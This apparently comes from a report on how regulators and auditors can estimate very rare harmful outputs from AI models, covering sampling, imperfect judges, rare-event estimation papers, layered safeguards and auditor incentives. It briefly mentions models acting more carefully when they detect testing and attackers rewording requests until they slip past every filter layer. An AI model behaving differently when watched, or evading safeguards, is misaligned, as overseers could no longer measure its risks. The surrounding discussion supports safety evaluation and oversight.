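Counting reported failures would be easier than sampling outputs, but it works only if the same share of failures is reported before and after the safeguards change. That seems unlikely when the first failure was in the news, because people will then look harder for the next one. Reports could easily increase even if the safeguards had improved.

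Repeated fixes also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. Common faults tend to show up first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. Because a fix can also introduce a new fault, clean outputs from the old version of a model are weaker evidence about the new version, and developers update their models often.

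### The judge makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the judge is always right. When there are millions of outputs to check, the judge will almost certainly be another AI model, at least for the first pass. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it lets through.

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity reviews a billion outputs from a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, it will flag 90 of the 100 real failures. It will also flag 0.1% of the harmless outputs, which is about a million, or about 11,000 false alarms for each real failure it finds.

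People can then read the flagged outputs. In a sample of 30 million, the judge would flag about 30,000, which one person could read in about three months at a minute each. Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats, described earlier, worked in much the same way. But reviewers also make mistakes, and if their specificity is also 99.9%, they will wrongly confirm about 30 of the false alarms, alongside about three real failures. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes for platform audits that at least two people classify each item, that auditors measure how often they agree, and that a panel of experts settle the disagreements. This should help a good deal here, since few items are disputed.

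Having people review only the outputs that the first judge flags does not catch the failures it misses. If the judge's sensitivity is s, a sample of n outputs in which no failures are found gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. Compared with 3/n, the limit is about 11% higher at 90% sensitivity and more than three times as high at 30%. Measuring sensitivity requires a collection of known failures, and a random sample contains almost none. The developer can write some, though a judge may find invented failures easier to spot than real ones.

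Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula subtracts the expected false alarms and scales up for the failures the judge missed. It works well for common problems. If the judge above flags 5% of outputs, the corrected rate is about 5.5%, and that rate hardly changes if the specificity is really 99.8%.

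At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the correction becomes unreliable because it subtracts one number from another that is almost identical. The judge's assumed false alarm rate is 1,000 per million. If the real figure is 1,001, the corrected failure rate is about twelve times too high. If it is 999, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating the false alarm rate to within a tenth of the failure rate would require testing the judge on about ten trillion outputs known to be harmless. Even if the false alarm rate were known exactly, a sample of a billion outputs would be too small, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 1,000 through chance alone, while the judge would find only 90 real failures.

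Even if a developer's judge has never raised a false alarm, its false alarm rate may not be zero. By the rule of three, a judge that has passed 10,000 harmless outputs without an error could still have a false alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean more than 3,000 false alarms for each real failure. For medical tests that have not yet produced a false positive, *The First Positive* (2000) recommends starting from an explicit estimate of the false positive rate and updating it as results arrive, instead of treating the rate as zero.

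Putting that upper limit on the judge's false-alarm rate into the correction would give an optimistic estimate of the model's failure rate, because the formula subtracts false alarms.

### What random sampling does well

Some large platforms already estimate how common harmful content is by sampling what users post. Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 reports from 2023 under the Digital Services Act. YouTube's Violative Video Rate estimates the percentage of violations that its systems failed to detect, based on human review of random samples. Snapchat draws random samples daily and publishes a Policy Violating Prevalence, which covers illegal content and breaches of its terms. Sekwenz and colleagues consider Snapchat's method the best practice among the reports because it includes confidence intervals and a margin of error of 5%. YouTube gave no sample size, and Meta mentioned only "continuous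 testing".

An auditor told that a violation rate has a 5% margin of error should ask whether that means five percentage points or 5% of the rate itself. A few hundred items are enough for a margin of five percentage points, but the result is useless for anything rare. If the margin is 5% of the rate, the sample must contain about 1,500 violations.

These methods suit problems that are reasonably common. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of about 96,000 items is enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Two samples of about 47,000 items each are usually enough to tell whether the rate has halved. If the rate were one in ten million, estimating it to within 20% would take about 960 million items.

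Sampling can also expose a false claim with relatively little effort. Suppose a developer reports that at most one output in 100,000 causes a defined type of harm. A regulator that judges 300,000 outputs should find about three failures or fewer. If it finds ten or more, the developer's figure is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of one in 100,000 would produce that many in only about one in 900 such samples. For the same reason, a modest number of test purchases can show that illegal products are common on an online marketplace.

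The regulator can sample the controls as well as the outputs. If a filter is supposed to run on every request, the logs should show whether it did. Ten records from the platforms where Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off would have revealed the problem, but only if those platforms had been included in the sample.

### Which outputs are in the sample?

A sample supports conclusions only about the outputs that had a chance of being in it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. In the earlier example of a filter that missed requests in Swahili, suppose that one request in a thousand is in Swahili. A clean sample of 30 million contains about 30,000 of them, so the failure rate in Swahili could still be 1 in 10,000. Sampling each language separately would fix this but require a larger total sample. Timing is a similar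 problem when failures come in bursts, because a clean sample from a month without a burst doesn't rule out failures after the next faulty update.

When the sample is collected also matters. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples taken before a platform moderates its content, which show what people try to post, from samples taken afterwards, which show what users see. They also cite research that found the availability of posts on Twitter fell by about 2% a month in the first 18 months. If harmful items are more likely to disappear, a late sample will make the service look safer than it was. A chatbot developer can avoid this by setting aside a random sample as the model produces its outputs.

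Most chatbot conversations are private, and false alarms lead reviewers to read more of them. In the 30 million outputs discussed above, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 harmless exchanges to find about three real failures. Some people will object to that even if the reviewers never see a name. If contracts with business customers prevent the developer from keeping their conversations, the sample will leave those customers out.

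A model may also behave more carefully when it detects that it is being tested. In that case, even three billion clean test outputs would be poor evidence about ordinary use, and a bigger test would not help. Sampling real traffic largely avoids this problem if reviewers choose the outputs after the model produces them, because the model then cannot tell which ones they will check.

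## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Random sampling wastes information because it counts every harmless output as a success, even if the model came close to producing a harmful one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write something it didn't write. Several research teams have used such calculations to estimate failure rates that would take too many samples to measure directly.

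### The same request 10,000 times

Safety tests often take only one answer to each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) checked how much this misses. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to bypass the safeguards. Each model answered each request once by always choosing the most probable next token, then 10,000 times with the usual random choice. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

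| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse. But the 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the model refuses it almost every time, yet there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

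The judge's mistakes could also inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look unsafe even if the model never failed. The Olmo result gives some reassurance. If every flag on Olmo's answers were a false alarm, spread evenly over the requests, the false alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000, which could account for only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. False alarms could account for more if Llama's style of refusal makes the judge err more often.

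### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, to estimate each request's failure rate from far fewer answers. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The tester draws k outputs from the copy and calculates

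estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Each output is weighted by P/Q, the original's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. Suppose the original fails once in 10 million tries and the copy fails half the time. About 250 of 500 outputs from the copy are harmful, and their average weight is 2 in 10 million. Adding up the weights of the harmful outputs and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10 million, which matches the original's failure rate. Sampling the original directly would take about 10 million outputs to find one failure.

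The copy must be able to produce every harmful output that the original can, a condition known as shared support. If Q(x) is zero for some kind of failure, that kind never turns up and the estimate is too low. Angell and colleagues can guarantee shared support by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's. But if Q(x) is still tiny, most tests miss that kind of failure and give too low an estimate, while the occasional test that finds it gives far too high an estimate because the weight is enormous.

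Long outputs make this worse, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the copy makes each token of a 500-token harmful answer 5% less likely than it should, the answer's weight is too high by a factor of about 140 billion.

On the harmful requests and on tests for flattery and made-up facts, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The evidence for lower rates is much thinner. The direct samples used for comparison had only 10,000 outputs per request, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 they would contain about one failure. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request for which direct sampling found no failures. For one request, the method estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, which the experiment could not confirm.

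A later test was less favourable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used the method to estimate failure rates for three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B from 1,024 outputs. The average of five runs missed the direct estimate by 31%, 44% and 129%, although these failures were not very rare, with rates between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26. The paper promotes a rival method, which missed by 14% to 26%.

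The new method samples only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, groups the partly written answers by how they seem to be developing, and generates extra continuations for groups that look likely to end badly. It then weights each answer so that the extra continuations don't bias the estimate. This helps if a regulator widens its definition of harm after an incident, because an altered copy of the model built to find the old kind of failure may rarely produce the new kind. In a test on a very small story-writing model, widening the definition raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Reusing the altered copy's samples gave an estimate of 12 in 100,000, while every version of the new method came within 15% of the true rate.

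With importance sampling, people can check the judge's work. One person could read 500 outputs in a little over eight hours, but they would need to be careful. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the copy fails half the time. The average weight is then 0.0002 for harmful outputs and 2 for harmless ones. Wrongly marking a single harmless output as harmful would make the estimate about 40 times too high. Reviewers can at least see which outputs have large weights and read those twice.

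### Extending the tail

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for one request at a time, but a regulator cares about all the requests a model will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use a small set of requests to forecast failures across a large one. The method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few requests where it is highest.

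If a service receives n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single request is likely to cause a failure. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues need to know how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as more requests arrive. They proceed as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier request.
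2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share S of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect it for many kinds of data, though not all.

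Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 it is 1 in 100,000. Extending the line through these two points gives a forecast of about 2% for the riskiest of a billion requests. If the first probability had been 2.8 in a million, the forecast would be only 0.2%, so an error of less than a factor of three in the test can change the forecast by about a factor of ten.

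Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including smaller test sets, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts usually erred on the side of caution, but a regulator relying on one would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating the risk.

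As a shortcut, most of these tests defined the elicitation probability as the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation but misses the many other ways a model can word the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead drew 100 to 500 answers per request and checked them for a telltale keyword. The scores often still followed a straight line, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

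Later work gives the approach modest support. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of *any* harmful answer instead of the chance of a single sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they could predict the worst cases in the other 70% fairly well. But the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two ways for the forecast to go wrong. The line may bend beyond the range of the test data, or the test set may lack the kind of task that scores highest in use. The second seems more serious for a regulator. If a dangerous kind of request makes up one in 100,000, a test set of 900 will almost certainly contain none, while a service with a billion requests a day will receive 10,000 of them. Fitting the line more carefully cannot correct for this.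 The study also found natural prompts for which the highest scores in use lay above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

### Down to one in a billion

Some researchers have studied much rarer failures by choosing simpler ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem that others have since worked on. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models, with one to four layers, and counted it as a "failure" when the model predicted one particular token next. They chose tokens that the models predicted between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, and used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true rates.

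Importance sampling did best, but here it meant searching for inputs that cause the failure, so it could not work if the search found none. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One method splits each set of activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them in every possible way, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method beat direct sampling but not importance sampling. It does not require anyone to find an actual failure, which matters if a model fails only on inputs that testers are very unlikely to guess.

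Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, approached the same task in stages. Their method breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps towards it and multiplies the probabilities:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(failure, given the last step)

Multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, each one in ten, gives one in a billion, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. The method samples the model's internal activations using a statistical approximation of how they vary, so some of the combinations it finds may not correspond to any text that a user could type. Parulekar and Liu say that theirs is "not a formal safety-certification method".

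The most impressive results so far are in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Its method also uses importance sampling, but trains the altered copy step by step to produce the rare event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. It was tested on more than 300 events in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, the event was a chosen token appearing anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For events in the smaller model with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 samples after training typically put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling would have taken, even including the training.

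Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answers. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 100 billion runs. A shortcut for a single token is to add up the probability that the model assigns to it at each step until it appears, which works even if it never does. There is no such shortcut for harmful advice, which a judge can recognise only by reading the answer.

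Harmful advice can also take many forms, and the method did less well on more complicated events. When the text had to include three particular words in any order, the method reduced computing only 11-fold for the rarest combination, and direct sampling took less computing for the other four. The altered copy may learn to fail in only a few easy ways. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostics can miss this, because the other kinds of failure are not in the sample.

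Another method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), explores rare texts by repeatedly making small changes to them. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own events with somewhat more compute, it estimated the fairly common ones accurately but found none with a rate below about 1 in 100,000.

### Scoring the estimates

Which of these methods is best depends on how their errors are scored. Squared relative error, the obvious choice, can favor a useless method. A method that always estimates zero scores 1, while one whose estimates are ten times too high scores 81. Lower scores are better, so the method that always makes the model look safe ranks higher.

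Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If the true rate is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is then 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives when it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true rates. That works for comparing methods in a laboratory, but a regulator does not know the true rates.

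Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse underestimates are:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. When α is 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low about as much as one that is ten times too high, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. With roughly equal penalties, the stepwise method beat the recombining method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate.

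A regulator should therefore say how it will weigh the two kinds of error before a developer chooses a method. An estimate that is usually too high may well be preferable for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Yang and colleagues measure error by the factor within which 95% of repeated estimates fall, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error. This measure is simpler, and a regulator might find it easier to explain.

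The "true" rates are uncertain too. At a rate of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs contain only about four failures, so the benchmark has a standard error of nearly 50%.

### From test requests to real users

| Work | How rare the failures were | What counted as a failure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of 90,000 requests | Mostly one particular harmful sentence | Token probabilities, or many answers per request |
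| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 answers | An answer that a judge marked as harmful | Model weights |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1 in 400 answers, or 1 in 80,000 for a very small model | A high score from a judge | Internal activations |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion inputs | One particular next token | Internal activations |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion outputs | Mostly one particular token in a short text | Model weights |

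Most of these methods need access that only the developer normally has. A regulator could have the developer run them, but it would want to choose the requests itself and check some of the estimates against direct samples. Extrapolation is the easiest for an outsider because it needs only repeated answers through the ordinary interface and the budget to collect them. Each estimate applies to a particular version of the model. If the service also has filters, the relevant failure is a harmful answer that they let through, so the tester needs to run them on every sampled output.

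A bigger difficulty is that users word the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about 1 in 8 million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 28% for one of its rewordings. The lower figure is too small to have been checked, but further sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more readily.

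An average over many wordings can still be useful if people phrase their requests much as they did before. It is a poor guide to the risk from someone who tries one wording after another and keeps whatever works. Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest request in a large set, which is closer to what such a person would find. But they assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, and they did not test users who adapt to the model's replies.

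*SCARCE* (2026) makes the threat explicit by asking for the failure rate per turn of conversation when a given fraction of users is hostile. If that fraction is η, then

failure rate = η × (rate for hostile users) + (1 − η) × (rate for everyone else)

This is the right question for a regulator, but the answer depends on how common hostile users are in real traffic, as it did for the attacks on consumer chatbots described earlier.

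Estimating rare failures in long conversations requires a model of the user as well as of the chatbot. Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling would work with a simulated user, but they did not try it. The simulated user's probabilities would cancel out of the weights, because the same simulation replies to both the original model and the altered copy. The estimate would still be only as realistic as the simulation, and the weights would multiply over every turn.

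There is even less evidence about agents, which take actions as well as write text. Jones and colleagues asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown and forecast its worst answers quite accurately. But choosing an answer is very different from deleting a company's database. Yang and colleagues discuss how to estimate the chance of such a deletion, but their experiments only involve short texts.

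### The remaining distance

These experiments have checked failure rates for realistic harmful answers only down to about 1 in 10,000. The adequate system in the running example fails once in a billion requests, which is 100,000 times less often. A legislature that wanted no more than one failure in 10¹² requests would be setting a limit another 1,000 times lower. The methods that reach one in a billion have been shown to do so only for the appearance of particular tokens, in models much smaller than the leading ones.

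The extrapolation gap is similar in size. Going from 900 test requests to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. The 86% figure comes from extrapolating across two, and the longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested spanned three. Starting from a million test requests would reduce the span to three. At 100 answers per request, this would require generating and judging 100 million answers, which a large developer could probably afford.

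The rates of some kinds of harm may also be easier to estimate than the gap of five orders of magnitude suggests. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is for harmful requests, whereas one in a billion is for all requests. If 1 in 100,000 requests is for bomb-making instructions, and the model gives usable instructions in response to 1 in 10,000 of those, the overall rate from such requests is one in a billion. So a regulator that knows how common dangerous requests are might need to measure only how often the model gives usable answers to them, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is feasible to measure.

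The test would have to include a wide range of wordings, because a few that often fail can account for most of the average failure rate. If one wording in 1,000 fails 28% of the time and the rest almost never fail, the average is nearly 3 in 10,000, but a test with 100 wordings would probably include none of the bad ones. The method also works only for harms that start with a recognisably dangerous request. It would not help with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in reply to an ordinary question, because the requests to test would be a large part of everything people ask.

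## What can an audit of the process show, and how reliable are such audits?

A process audit examines whether safeguards are well designed, exist in practice and operate as described. It can reveal faults that a sample of outputs would almost never show, such as a filter that nobody connected to one of the company's products, even before any harmful output occurs. But the auditor sees only part of what the company does, and the company often pays for the audit.

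### From risks to records

An audit of this kind has four steps. Take a hypothetical developer that wants to stop its model from giving out usable bomb-making instructions:

1. Map the risks. The auditor lists the ways someone could get such instructions, including through the public chatbot, business customers' software, and test versions that staff and contractors use.
2. Match each risk to a control, meaning a specific measure that is supposed to prevent or catch it. If a route has no control, the auditor has already found a problem.
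3. Test the design. The auditor asks whether the control would work if everyone did what the documents describe. A filter that recognises only English would fail this test if the model also answers in Swahili.
4. Test the operation. The auditor draws records from the whole period, often a year, and checks whether the control ran each time and whether staff acted on what it flagged.

The later steps depend on the first. A complete map of the ways to access Anthropic's models would have included the contractor platforms where its biological weapons filters were off. But an auditor who relied on the company's own list of risks would have missed those platforms too.

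### The audit risk model

Financial auditors decide how much testing to do with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would then miss it. The auditor can't change the first two but can reduce the third by testing more.

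Suppose the auditor estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and wants an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the controls are useless, control risk is 100% and detection risk can be at most about 6%.

Audits under the Digital Services Act must provide reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that no important error went undetected. With a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. For example, if 40 out of 100 audits involved an important error and the auditor missed five of those errors, the auditor would give 65 clean opinions: 60 where there was no error and five where it was missed. About 8% of the clean opinions would then be wrong.

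For AI safeguards, an "error" might be a false statement that a filter ran on all traffic. Auditors can use the same formula, but they would mostly have to guess the inherent and control risks, because few AI developers have had audits of this kind. The result is the chance that the auditor has missed an important error, not the chance that a request leads to a harmful output.

### Sixty clean records

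Suppose the developer requires a second engineer to approve every change to its filters. The auditor draws 60 changes at random from the past year and finds an approval for each. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that the deviation rate (the share of cases in which the control did not operate as described) is below about 3/60, or 5%.

If one of the 60 approvals is missing, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%. To accept one deviation and still claim a rate below 5%, the auditor would need a sample of 93. A deviation does not prove that the control is broken, because a control that fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of showing at least one deviation in a sample of 60.

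There is no general way to convert a deviation rate into a rate of harmful outputs. Most unapproved changes to a filter are probably harmless, but a single bad one could expose millions of requests. A 5% limit on the deviation rate therefore cannot be compared directly with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, even though it is 500,000 times higher.

Auditors can test automated controls more efficiently than manual ones. Ordinary software that handled a case correctly once should handle it the same way until someone changes it, so an auditor can test it a few times and then concentrate on who was able to change it. This method is good for checking that a filter ran, but it is not enough to show that the filter recognised dangerous material, because an AI filter makes mistakes even when it is working normally.

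### Multiplying the layers

Developers can try to bridge the gap between 5% and 10⁻⁷ by using several safeguards at once. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for bomb-making instructions, and the developer has three layers of defence. It trains the model to refuse, one filter blocks dangerous requests, and another blocks dangerous answers. Testers try 60 dangerous requests or answers on each layer separately, and each layer stops all 60. Each layer therefore misses at most about 5%. If the misses are independent, the overall failure rate is at most about

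1/100,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 800 million

That is close to the adequate system in the running example, and it took only 180 tests.

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous requests use a disguise that defeats all three layers, and that each layer independently misses 4% of the rest. Each layer still misses about 5% overall, so testing each layer separately would give much the same results as before. But in this *inadequate* system, all three layers fail together on about 1% of dangerous requests, and the overall failure rate is about 1 in 10 million. Adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

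Layers can fail together for many reasons:

- The developer may have trained both filters on the same examples, so they have the same blind spots.
- One setting may control several safeguards. The flag that switched off blocking on Anthropic's contractor platforms also switched off logging, which could have helped staff notice the problem.
- An attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets past everything.
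- Someone may steal the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a thief could run it without the protections on the company's public service.

Testing the layers together partly solves this problem. If testers send 300 dangerous requests through all the layers of each system, the system with the shared weakness has only about a 5% chance of stopping them all, while the one with independent layers has a 96% chance. This takes far fewer tests than the 30 million random outputs needed to tell apart the two systems in the running example. But it works only if the test requests include the disguises that real users try, about as often as they try them.

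An auditor can also look for shared causes directly by asking what data each filter was trained on, which settings affect more than one safeguard, and who can change those settings. This may be the most useful part of a process audit for very rare failures, because the answers are often in the design documents long before anything goes wrong.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The discussion so far assumes that auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year.

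The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

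The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers' readings.

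Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention from the regulator.

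The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms can't be the only reason for the improvement. The new system didn't eliminate false reporting, as auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

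The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. It can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat readings, because the researchers introduced them together. Reports became more accurate when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the measures depend on each other. For example, repeat readings alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

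Two features of Gujarat may have helped. The regulator already punished bad readings severely and had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. The engineers could also measure the same chimney again, usually within a couple of weeks. A second auditor could recheck an AI developer's 60 approvals in much the same way, but would find it harder to recheck a judgement that a filter's design was sound.

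### Planning rules and surprise inspections

Other studies examine whether regulating management reduces harm. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) covers just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants during the 1990s, when 14 states began requiring plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Plants under these rules cut toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

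This supports planning duties, but the plants reported their own releases. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller (2004) warn that up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes the related point that closer monitoring can raise or lower *reported* pollution, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. Bennear's study compares plants with and without planning duties, so it provides little evidence about who should choose or pay an auditor.

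Workplace inspections are closer to an audit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% more.

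The same researchers later found a smaller effect in a much larger study of a federal programme for workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, across 13,251 workplaces, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). For workplaces actually inspected, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400.

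Employers neither chose nor paid these inspectors. That may be one reason the inspections seem to have worked, but neither study compared them with private audits, and the threat of penalties may have mattered more. The effect was modest, and the researchers could measure it only because injuries are common, so it is hard to say how similar inspections would affect a failure that happens once in a billion requests.

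### Paper compliance

A company can satisfy an auditor without becoming safer. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argues that this is common under American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme works, especially after something has gone wrong. In one harassment case, an employer won partly because it had a policy, a complaints procedure and a two-hour training session.

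Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct. In interviews with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, most said that their employer's ethics code had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. Krawiec found only three large studies of the compliance measures recommended in American sentencing guidelines, and none showed that they deterred lawbreaking. In the most recent, companies with more of these measures had more wilful and repeated violations of safety law. Companies may use the measures as cover, as the researchers suspected, or may adopt them because they have been in trouble.

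A defender of audits can reply that auditors can check documents against what staff did. An auditor could pick 60 alerts from a developer's monitoring system and trace how staff handled each one, and a policy that nobody had read would fail that test. The sentencing-guideline study looked at whether companies had these measures, which is a weaker test than checking whether the measures operated throughout the year.

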